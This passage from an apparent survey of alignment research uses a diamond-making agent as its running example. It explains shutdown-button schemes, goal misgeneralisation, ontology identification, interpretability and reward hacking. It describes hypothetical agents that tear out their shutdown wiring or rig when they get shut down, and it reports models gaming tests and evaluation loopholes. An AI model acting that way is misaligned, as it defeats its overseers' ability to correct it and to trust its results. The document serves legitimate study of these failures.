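The scheme fails in several ways. The controller has no reason to keep the button working. If it can use the copper in the button's wiring to make an extra 0.1 gram of diamond, tearing out the wiring is worth 10.1 and leaving it is worth 10. It would also leave the button out of any second machine it built if that saved a little copper.

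The controller also plans as if nobody will press the button. A faster heating schedule might yield 11 grams if it runs to the end but start a fire if anyone interrupts it. Even if the designers set $U_S$ to −1,000 for a fire, the compensation rises to 1,011, which brings the total back to 11, and the controller chooses the faster schedule because 11 is more than 10. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has much the same problem.

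Soares and his co-authors call a subtler failure "managing the news". Suppose the day's carbon may be rich, yielding 14 grams of diamond, or poor, yielding 6. If the engineer presses the button at random, the expected yield when she doesn't press it is 10 grams. By giving up a gram, the controller can rig an alarm so that she presses the button exactly when the carbon is poor. The button then stays unpressed only on rich days, which makes rigging the alarm worth 13 grams instead of 10. The alarm produces no extra diamond, and the controller has arranged a shutdown on half the days.

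A causal version of the compensation removes this failure. It is based on what the yield would have been on the same day, with the same carbon, if nobody had pressed the button. Rigging the alarm is then worth 9, so the controller doesn't do it. The controller would still tear out the wiring to gain 0.1 gram and choose the schedule that risks a fire.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

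In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers 10 grams by evening to 9 grams by evening, and 5 grams by noon to 4 grams by noon, but has no preference between stopping at noon and stopping in the evening. It doesn't rank the two as equal either, so its preferences violate the completeness axiom. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, an agent with these preferences maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

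One rule that fits this description gives equal weight to every possible time of shutdown. Suppose the controller is equally likely to be shut down at noon with 5 grams of diamond or in the evening with 10. By giving up a gram, it can reduce the chance of a noon shutdown to 1%. An ordinary maximiser makes this trade because its expected yield rises from 7.5 to 8.95 grams. Thornley's agent compares the average of 5 and 10, which is 7.5, with the average of 4 and 9, which is 6.5, and so does not interfere with the button.

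Unlike the compensated agent, this agent takes the possibility of a shutdown into account. If its utility function scores a fire at −1,000, the agent rates a heating schedule very poorly when a shutdown at noon would cause the building to burn down, because that outcome counts in full even if a noon shutdown is unlikely.

This agent has other weaknesses. Using the wiring for an extra 0.1 gram at either time raises the average to 7.6, as long as some small chance of a noon shutdown remains, so this agent too will sacrifice the button for a trivial gain. It can also raise the average by making the shutdown depend on the quality of the carbon. Suppose rich and poor carbon are equally likely, and rich carbon yields 7 grams by noon and 14 by evening, while poor carbon yields 3 and 6. If the controller arranges to be stopped at noon exactly when the carbon is poor, the average of its two outcomes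 rises from 7.5 to 8.5, so it would give up as much as a gram to arrange this.

Thornley answers that people will usually be able to catch such behaviour. An agent that won't give up resources to avoid an early shutdown also won't give them up to hide what it is doing, if hiding would only help it avoid shutdown. The same applies if it builds other machines that lack its indifference, and its designers can watch for that and train against it. This answer works as long as hiding something takes more resources than revealing it. If the agent would have to spend time or diamond to tell the engineer about the missing wiring, saying nothing uses fewer resources.

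## Finding the goal's objects in a learned world model

An agent can meet a goal about its observations by faking them, for instance with a delusion box, so Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world. He gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from his mental model that they are reasonably happy.

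The agent is usually unsure what state the world is in, so it averages over the possibilities. Let $q$ be the model it has learned, $z$ a possible history of the model's internal states, and $u_q$ the utility function applied to that model. The utility of a history $h$ is

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

### A goal about something the agent cannot see

Hibbard's main example is a world of three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each either 0 or 1. They change at every step according to the rules

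$$s_t = r_{t-1}\oplus v_{t-1}\ \text{(with probability 0.99)},\qquad r_t=s_{t-1},\qquad v_t=r_{t-1}.$$

$\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. With probability 0.01, $s$ takes the opposite value. The agent has two readings, which normally show $s$ and $v$. It can overwrite both with values of its choice, which is Hibbard's version of the delusion box. At each step it guesses $r$, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Its actions don't affect the three variables.

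As long as $s$ follows its rule, the variables usually repeat a cycle of seven steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ (shown) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $r$ (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $v$ (shown) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent doesn't know these rules at first, so it learns them during a training period. It can tell from the readings that something is hidden, because they are 1 and 0 at both step 1 and step 4, but different readings follow. If the agent overwrites the readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes without losing count, so the current position in the cycle must be stored somewhere outside the display. The agent looks for the shortest model that explains all this. Hibbard had a computer check 1,458 candidate models, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

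After training, the agent switches to the goal its designers wrote before it had learned anything. They defined the target as the variable that neither reading shows, and in the learned model this description fits $r$. Since $r$ always equals the previous value of $s$, an agent that watches its readings can guess correctly every time.

An agent can overwrite its readings with anything, but its score depends on $r$, which the readings don't affect. Once it has overwritten them, it has to predict $r$ from memory, and at each step there is a 1% chance that $s$ breaks its rule without the agent noticing. Its next guess is right with probability 0.99 after one step without real readings, about 0.96 after seven, 0.72 after 70, and 0.51 after 350, which is barely better than chance. Overwriting the readings therefore lowers the agent's expected utility, so the agent leaves them intact.

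In another of Hibbard's examples, the agent has to predict a variable that it can see, one step ahead. The variable takes a random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. If the agent watches the variable, it scores 1 on three steps out of four and 0.5 on average on the other, for a mean of 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its reading, the mean falls to 0.5. It could make the reading match its prediction every time, but the goal compares the prediction with the variable in the model, not the reading.

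The protection depends on $s$ sometimes breaking its rule by chance. If it never did, an agent that knew the rules and the current state could predict $r$ forever without further readings. Hibbard points out that it would then place no extra value on continuing to observe. The agent would be indifferent to blinding itself, so even a trivial benefit, such as saving its camera's electricity, would be enough to make it do so. A real diamond press is never that predictable, but the agent decides by its model. An agent whose model wrongly treats the press as perfectly predictable would also expect to lose nothing by switching off its camera.

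Hibbard's approach also requires the designers' description to match the right variable in a model they have never seen. The description could match nothing, several variables, or the wrong variable, even if the model predicts perfectly. Suppose the agent had learned a model that stores the opposite of $r$ and reverses it wherever the rules use it. The model's predictions would stay the same, but "the variable that neither reading shows" would pick out the reversed value. The agent would then guess $r$ wrongly at every step and score every guess as correct. Hibbard's agent avoids this because the reversed model takes slightly longer to write down.

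Hibbard hopes that designers of real agents will know enough about the world to write descriptions that identify the intended objects. He suggests a goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", with text and images to help the agent recognise John Smith. He assumes that some algorithm can do the matching but doesn't specify its details.

### What diamond is made of, and how a model represents it

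A model's ontology is the set of things it treats as existing, such as atoms, stones or people. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the diamond task to distinguish two obstacles to defining a goal over a learned ontology. With an *unknown substrate*, the designers don't know what diamond is fundamentally made of. With an *unknown representation*, they may know exactly what diamond is but not how to find it in the agent's model.

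Arbital illustrates an unknown substrate with hypothetical designers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their agent has unlimited computing power, but it considers only worlds made of indivisible atoms. Its model stores each atom as a number for its element, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is 6, so the utility function counts the sixes that are bonded to exactly four other sixes.

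The agent then observes experiments that indivisible atoms can't explain. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow this. The simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside this imagined computer, and would give no value to the stones in its own press. Arbital does not predict what the agent would do.

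People who learn about protons conclude that carbon atoms contain six of them, and go on valuing diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and reports no known formula for it. The step can also require a choice. An agent that discovers neutrons must decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. Arbital's definition of diamond allows any number of neutrons, but only because it was written by people who already knew about neutrons.

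An unknown representation can cause trouble much sooner, even if the agent discovers no new physics. Suppose the agent finds that it can predict faster by storing a whole crystal as a single object with a lattice type and a volume. Its model then no longer lists the crystal's atoms, so the utility function finds no carbon atoms and counts no diamond. AIXI has an extreme form of this problem, because its world models are arbitrary programs and designers have no general way to find diamond inside them.

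Arbital discusses several remedies. The designers could restrict the agent to models in a language they can read, such as networks of causes and effects, and hope that the best model has a category for diamond. They could search the model for a structure that fits a description of carbon, and search again whenever the model changes. They could also show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as whatever caused them, but the photographer's lamp also caused them. If several things match, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant. To do that, it would have to find the programmers in its model, and its idea of a programmer could fail just as its idea of carbon did.

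In comments on the entry, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objects that much of this difficulty comes from the choice of example. Because diamond is so easy to define, designers are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which he considers a dead end even for diamond. An agent that learned what a programmer is from its perceptions could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. Christiano agrees that getting an agent to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thinks Arbital's account is a strange way to approach it. His objection is strong against a fixed count of sixes, but relearning the concept works only if the examples and the learning method still pick out diamond when the agent has many more concepts to choose from.

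### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes translating an agent's utility function whenever the agent replaces its model. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal is no longer well defined in its new model. De Blanc looks for a mapping $\phi$ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent can then score a new state by averaging the old states' utilities over that distribution.

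In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The mapping should let either model do the other's work. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the tables of probabilities with which action $x$ moves the agent between squares in the old and new models, and let $\phi^{-1}$ be a second mapping, from old states to new ones. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting in the new model:

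$$\phi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\phi\approx T_1^x.$$

De Blanc requires the same in the other direction, and requires that the two models agree on what the agent will see. A program starts from random mappings and adjusts them to reduce the total mismatch. The best of ten runs produced the following $\phi$:

| New square | Old square it corresponds to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
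| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The new model's two end squares map to the old model's two end squares, and its middle square is split almost equally between old squares 2 and 3. In both models, only the right end has any utility, so the agent still goes there.

The right end is easy to translate because the agent can see when it is there. If the goal had been to stand on old square 2, the new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The agent would get about half credit for standing in the middle of the corridor, whether or not its designers would want that.

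De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and both models must have the same sensors and actions. It takes too much computation for large models, and the search can settle on a poor mapping. It always returns the best mapping it finds, even if the new model contains nothing like what the old goal was about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation, a linear function that converts one ontology's features into another's exactly. If such a function exists, a goal that is a weighted sum of the old features can be computed from the new ones without error. Otherwise, the designers learn that the goal doesn't carry over in this way.

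*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when a translation between two models' hidden variables is guaranteed to exist. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two halves of a broken stone but use different hidden variables to explain the halves. Suppose also that Bob's variable accounts for everything the halves have in common, so that once he knows it, neither half gives him more information about the other. The paper proves that Bob's variable then determines anything Alice could work out from each half on its own. For example, if she can tell from each half that the stone is diamond, the halves share that information, so Bob's variable has to include it.

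The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are nearly met. It applies to what the stone is made of but not to its total weight, which nobody can work out from half a stone. It guarantees only that a translation exists, but the designers still have to find it. In Hibbard's example, $r$ and its opposite determine each other completely, and an agent that uses the wrong one scores zero in the real world.

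### Whether anyone can write the function by hand

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that in a capable learner, no hand-written utility function can work for a complex goal in the real world. He considers the two obvious inputs for such a function, using the example of an agent meant to make diamond. If the input is the agent's observations, the designers have to know what a universe full of diamond would look like through its sensors. The agent would also lose utility whenever it looked away from its diamonds to make more, and a new kind of camera would make the function useless. If the input is the state of the agent's world model, the function stops working when the agent learns a better way to represent the world. To avoid this, the designers would have to know in advance how a machine far more capable than they are will represent diamond.

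Millidge concludes that the agent must learn its utility function from examples of scored situations, often scored by people, and keep updating it as its model changes. Chess and Go are exceptions because their rules define both what exists and what counts as winning.

Millidge admits he can't prove that writing a utility function by hand is impossible, and some of his points have answers. A utility function on whole histories can give credit for diamonds that the agent saw earlier. Arbital notes that programmers might be able to keep a goal attached to the model by hand if they can read the model's updates fast enough, or if most updates leave some levels of the model unchanged. Designers could also write the goal in human concepts and have the agent learn only how those concepts map to its model. Millidge replies that this is nearly the same as learning the utility function, because any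 mistake in the learned mapping is a mistake in the goal.

His optimism about learned functions is more doubtful. He expects a utility function to generalise about as well as the rest of the agent, since both would be networks trained in similar ways. If a planner pushed the function far beyond its training examples, he thinks the scores would be mostly noise and the agent's actions would become incoherent, which would limit the harm it could do.

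The main reply is that an expected-utility maximiser acts coherently whatever its utility function, even a broken one. Suppose a network learns to score stones from photographs and, outside its examples, gives its highest scores to bright glare. A planner that uses it would build and protect lamps as competently as it would have made diamond. AIXI is a more general example, since in theory it can pursue a reward that depends only on its inputs, and do so perfectly coherently for as long as it runs. A broken function might produce the noise that Millidge describes, but designers can't count on that.

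### Reading and editing what networks have learned

All these proposals are easier to carry out if trained networks contain recognisable concepts. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported an early success in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

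Mini and colleagues examined the activations halfway through the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels there tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations of these channels with activations from another maze. The network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. When they raised a single activation out of 32,768, the network often moved to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

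Editing the channels gave only partial control over the network. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how likely the network was to take the path to a chosen square, editing one channel averaged 0.647 and editing all 11 averaged 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. It's also unclear whether the edits changed the network's goal. The network behaved as if the cheese were in a new place, but the edits could equally have changed its representation of the maze, just as an agent built to make diamonds could be wrong about where its diamonds are and still have the same goal.

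Later studies look more directly at networks' predictions about the world. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two world models that had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's activations, could recover the score and object positions from both models. Linear probes did almost as well as more complex ones, which suggests that the models store these facts in a fairly simple form. Shifting the activations in the direction a probe had identified changed the models' predictions accordingly.

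The second test matters because a network may contain information it doesn't use. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses this distinction and adds that an edit should change its target without disturbing unrelated information. If an edit meant to add a diamond also alters the temperature of the press, a planner will draw the wrong conclusions from the edit.

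A planner also needs a concept to keep its meaning over many predicted steps. A feature that represents diamond now but something else 20 steps into a prediction would be useless for scoring long plans. According to *RolloutFaith* (2026), earlier tests examined a model at a single step or compared its outputs after external changes, but did not make one internal edit and follow its effect through the model's later predictions. *Compact but Moving* (2026) investigates whether a small internal correction stays effective as the model continues predicting on its own.

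Some networks learn to plan without being built as explicit planners. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network was rewarded for solving puzzles and was not given a model of the game. Of its 96 channels, 59 store planned moves. A strong activation on a square in one of these channels means that a box on that square will go in a particular direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and trims them when they hit obstacles. The weights that extend a path encode how each move changes a box's position, so they form part of a world model.

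Erasing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Edits to the box channels made the network switch to the move the researchers intended in 86.3% of cases. Taufeeque and colleagues also strengthened the weights that extend paths, which let the network solve a 40 × 40 puzzle even though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

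A concept can be much harder to edit in a larger network. In the grid experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a run where the agent or the goal was on a different square. This never changed the model's next move in 456 runs when they did it in any single layer. It always did when they replaced the activations in every layer, but that comes close to giving the model a different input. The information seems to be spread across layers, so a designer may not find a single place to change it.

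Some world models don't contain the concept. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a model of the type LeCun proposed, trained on a task in which a pusher moves and most of the image stays still. A probe's estimates of the pusher's position were off by 163 pixels, barely better than the error of about 165 from always guessing the average position. The predicted cost hardly varied across 1,000 random plans, so a planner had almost no basis for choosing between them. A model trained on another pushing task had none of these faults. Across 28 versions, every model whose predictions barely responded to actions failed, but the others succeeded between 1% and 83% of the time.

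### Redirecting a network's own search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposed using a network's learned concepts to set its goal directly. Engineers would find the network's internal concept for what they want, find the part of the network that searches for plans, and rewire the search to target that concept. For the diamond task, they would connect the search to the network's concept of diamond. They would not need to know which goal training had produced, because they would overwrite it.

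The proposal assumes that the network has a suitable concept and a general-purpose search that can take different goals. Wentworth's work with Lorell gives some support to the first assumption. The second is more controversial. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, shortcuts that work for particular problems. A network that can perform only $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans, so most of its skill must lie in choosing which plans to consider. If it learned to propose plans for making graphite, making it pick the plan that produces the most diamond may not help much.

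Wentworth replied that a search can generate its own heuristics for a new goal. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to any target as a guide. He also pointed out that people redirect their planning all the time. One colleague had, at various times, to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad and deal with complaints from neighbours.

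Another commenter used Stockfish to argue that redirection may work but perform badly. Stockfish's search can take a new goal, such as having as many pawns as possible, but its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames are designed for winning. An engine redirected to collecting pawns would have to work without these, and would probably lose to one designed to collect pawns. Shah later accepted that a network could have a search that calls itself on smaller problems, and that engineers might redirect only the outermost call. He still expected real systems to depend more on skills specific to their training.

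The experiments so far don't settle the disagreement. The Sokoban network does something like a search, but the features that start its paths respond to the boxes and targets of that one game. Researchers could steer the maze network towards many squares, but not towards a different kind of goal. Neither experiment shows that engineers can take a search that learned one goal and give it another without losing much of its skill.

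Wentworth himself doubts that the method is reliable enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that engineers will need to redirect the search repeatedly during training, because both the search and the concepts will keep changing. After each update, they would have to check that the chosen feature still represents diamond.

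## Training a network on a written objective

Engineers usually give a network its goal by training it, not by modifying a search procedure it has already learned. When the trained policy runs without the objective, what it pursues depends on its learned parameters.

### How a reward changes a network

A policy network takes in the history so far, or a recent part of it such as the latest image, and outputs a probability for each action. Let $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ be the probability of action $a$ after history $h$ when the network's parameters are $\theta$. The network plays an episode, choosing actions at random with these probabilities, while a separate program computes the reward at each step. For every action taken, the learning algorithm then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered that action's probability. It moves the parameters so as to make the action more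 likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_{t-1}),$$

where $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

Suppose a press controller has a single parameter, $\theta$, and chooses the hot setting with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The hot setting makes diamond and earns a reward of 1, while the cold setting earns 0. The controller starts at $\theta=0$, where it picks each setting half the time. With $\alpha=1$, its first hot choice raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and the probability of choosing hot to 62%, and its second raises the probability to 71%. Cold choices leave $\theta$ unchanged because the update is multiplied by the reward, which is zero. The controller ends up almost always choosing hot,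 although nothing in it represents diamond or reward. The learning algorithm used the reward to update $\theta$, but the controller never received it as an input.

Many of the experiments below use a refinement called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A second output, the critic, predicts the reward still to come, and PPO reinforces actions that lead to more reward than the critic predicted. PPO also limits how far each update can change the policy.

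Suppose every training episode contains exactly one shiny object, which is always a diamond. A program that rewards collecting diamonds and a program that rewards collecting shiny things would then give the same rewards in every episode. With the same starting parameters and random choices, they would produce the same updates and therefore the same network. So the designers' choice between the two programs can't affect what the network does when it later finds a piece of glass. Its behavior there depends on the inductive biases of the network and the learning algorithm, meaning which patterns they pick up most easily. A high training score rules out only goals that would have scored badly in training.

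### Learned search and misgeneralised goals

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, examine the possibility that training produces a network that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything.

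"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the learning algorithm the *base optimiser* and the objective it uses the *base objective*. If the algorithm finds a network that itself searches through options, that network is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the objective guiding its search is the *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training. The paper compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced human brains that plan for other things, including, at times, having no children, though Hubinger et al. do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

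A mesa-objective can match the base objective in training and differ elsewhere, which Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to search for routes to red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would plan a route to the furniture. The *inner alignment* problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, while the *outer alignment* problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend.

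Mesa-optimisation concerns how a network computes and goal misgeneralisation concerns how it behaves, so either can occur without the other. A network that simply moves towards red patches would misgeneralise in the same maze without searching for plans. A network that searches for plans to make diamond wherever its designers put it is a mesa-optimiser whose goal has generalised correctly. The Sokoban network that stores and extends planned paths comes close to this second case. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a mesa-optimiser might still be dangerous if it pursued the correct goal by unacceptable means.

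Goal misgeneralisation can be defined by comparing policies. Let $E$ be the training environments, $E'$ the new ones, $R$ the reward used in training, and $\pi^R$ a policy that maximises it. A policy $\pi$ misgeneralises if there is another reward $R'$ such that

$$\pi|_{E}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{E}\approx\pi^{R}|_{E},\qquad \pi|_{E'}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{E'}\not\approx\pi^{R}|_{E'}.$$

This definition alone is too broad, because every policy is optimal under some reward function. Even an agent that walked into a wall would count as competently pursuing some goal.

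Langosco and colleagues avoid this by fixing a list of plausible goals beforehand. They ask whether an agent's path is more probable under a policy that pursues one of those goals or under a "device", a simple rule that links observations to actions. In a gridworld test, they constructed paths that led reliably to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that these came from a goal-directed agent. For paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route, the probability was about 7%. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for large environments and that useful lists of goals are hard to draw up.

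### The coin in CoinRun

The same researchers, Langosco and colleagues, gave the first demonstrations in 2021. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid monsters and pits to reach a coin. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put it in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

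The agents might have learned to run to the wall rather than to run right, since both goals fit this behaviour. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it. However, the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and these values did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

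In another environment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When it was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A third agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. In training, chests were twice as common as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When keys were instead twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

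Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. For this remedy, designers need to know which accidental feature to vary. In the diamond laboratory, for example, they would have to think of glass before they could add it.

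Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to correct the goal without giving the agent any rewards in the new levels. Their method, ACE, used images from 50 of the new levels to produce two rewards consistent with the original training, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person could then pick the correct one from two pictures. The team tested four agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

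| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Trained in the standard way | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person picked the reward | 71.70% |

An agent that always runs right will hit many coins by accident, as the first row shows. The standard agent's small lead in the second row could come from dying less often, so it isn't evidence of partial success. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, whereas the ACE agent turned back. ACE's improvement is real but incomplete, and outsiders can't easily check it because ACE is proprietary to the company that employs some of the researchers.

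### Goals that survive later training

CoinRun agents trained on one task, but engineers now train most advanced models in several stages with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the lasting effects of the earlier stages. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one such goal and others on two in succession, with 3 million steps for each goal. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, often unfamiliar ones, and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects for 100 episodes each.

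The agents had largely consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings. Excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in almost 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, perhaps because networks of this type learn shapes more readily. The agents also still valued features of their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

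Brown and Young explain these results with a model that has only ten variables per agent, compared with the network's 4.8 million parameters. In a simplified version, each feature has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training raises the goal object's worth to a fixed level, say 4, by changing the values of its features equally. If $\phi$ marks the goal's features with ones and $w$ lists the current values, each stage of training makes the change

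$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{4-\phi\cdot w}{\phi\cdot\phi}\,\phi.$$

All values start at zero in the following example.

| Training | Red | Ring | Cross | Worth of a red ring | Worth of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

After the first stage, the red cross is already worth 2 to the agent because it is red. The second stage only has to add 2 more, and half of that goes to redness, so the agent never learns to value crosses much, while it still values rings as much as before. In this simplified version, it even prefers its old goal, the red ring, to its new one, the red cross. When it picks one of the two, it picks the red ring 73% of the time.

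In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs across 298 agents, compared with 77% for a version that considered only the last stage of training. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so order mattered less overall than in the example. These results come from one type of network and one learning algorithm in mazes, with a single training run for each agent. Brown and Young hope to extend the theory to the multi-stage training of advanced language models, but their results don't establish that it would work there.

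### Tests and proofs as rewards

Engineers also train language models on formal goals. After a model has learned to predict text, they often continue training it with reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program can check. The program might run unit tests on the model's code or check every step of a mathematical proof. Unlike rewards learned from human ratings, these rewards don't require a person to judge the answer.

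Such rewards work best for proofs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, argue that the gap between the reward and the intended goal can disappear when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and the checker accepts only valid proofs. The designer still has to state the right theorem, just as a proof that the press is safe depends on an accurate model of the press.

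Unit tests are less reliable because they check only some cases. Suppose three tests check a function that averages the weights of a batch of diamonds. A program that crashes on an empty batch may pass all three, and so will one that just stores the three expected answers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that a more capable model can produce sophisticated code that passes every test but has a subtle bug. Strong optimisation of an incomplete criterion is enough to cause this, even without any attempt to deceive.

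Tests can also fail correct programs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set, though OpenAI had chosen to examine the problems most likely to have faults. In training, such a test would withhold reward from a correct program and reward one that happened to match the test's unstated requirements.

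Even with sound tests, somebody has to decide how to treat a pass obtained by cheating. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found in June 2026 that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changed greatly depending on how it scored cheating. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

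Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single reward with a large collection of requirements, and testing the model on requirements it has never seen. Each requirement has a loss function $\ell$, a distribution $\mathcal D$ of situations and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. The aim is to find a policy $h$ that minimises the probability of violating a requirement drawn at random from the whole population $\mathcal T$:

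$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\Big].$$

The thresholds prevent success at one thing from making up for failure at another. Suppose a company trains a self-driving car to imitate human drivers. A version that imitates them more closely on wide, empty roads could have a better average score than a version that avoids rare hazards. With separate thresholds, improving the imitation gains nothing once it is good enough, and the car still fails if it hits things.

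Checking a policy takes a lot of data. Their simplest method needs 3,506 fresh requirements, with 10 examples of each, and an equally large sample from the training requirements. This is enough to estimate, within 0.1 and with 95% confidence, how much worse the policy does on the whole population than on its training requirements. The difference is measured in squared violations on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is a coarse margin. The guarantee also assumes that the fresh requirements are an independent sample from the full population of things the designers want. If the engineers who write the requirements all overlook the empty batch, passing thousands of those requirements gives no evidence about how the policy handles one.

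### Whether trained policies seek reward

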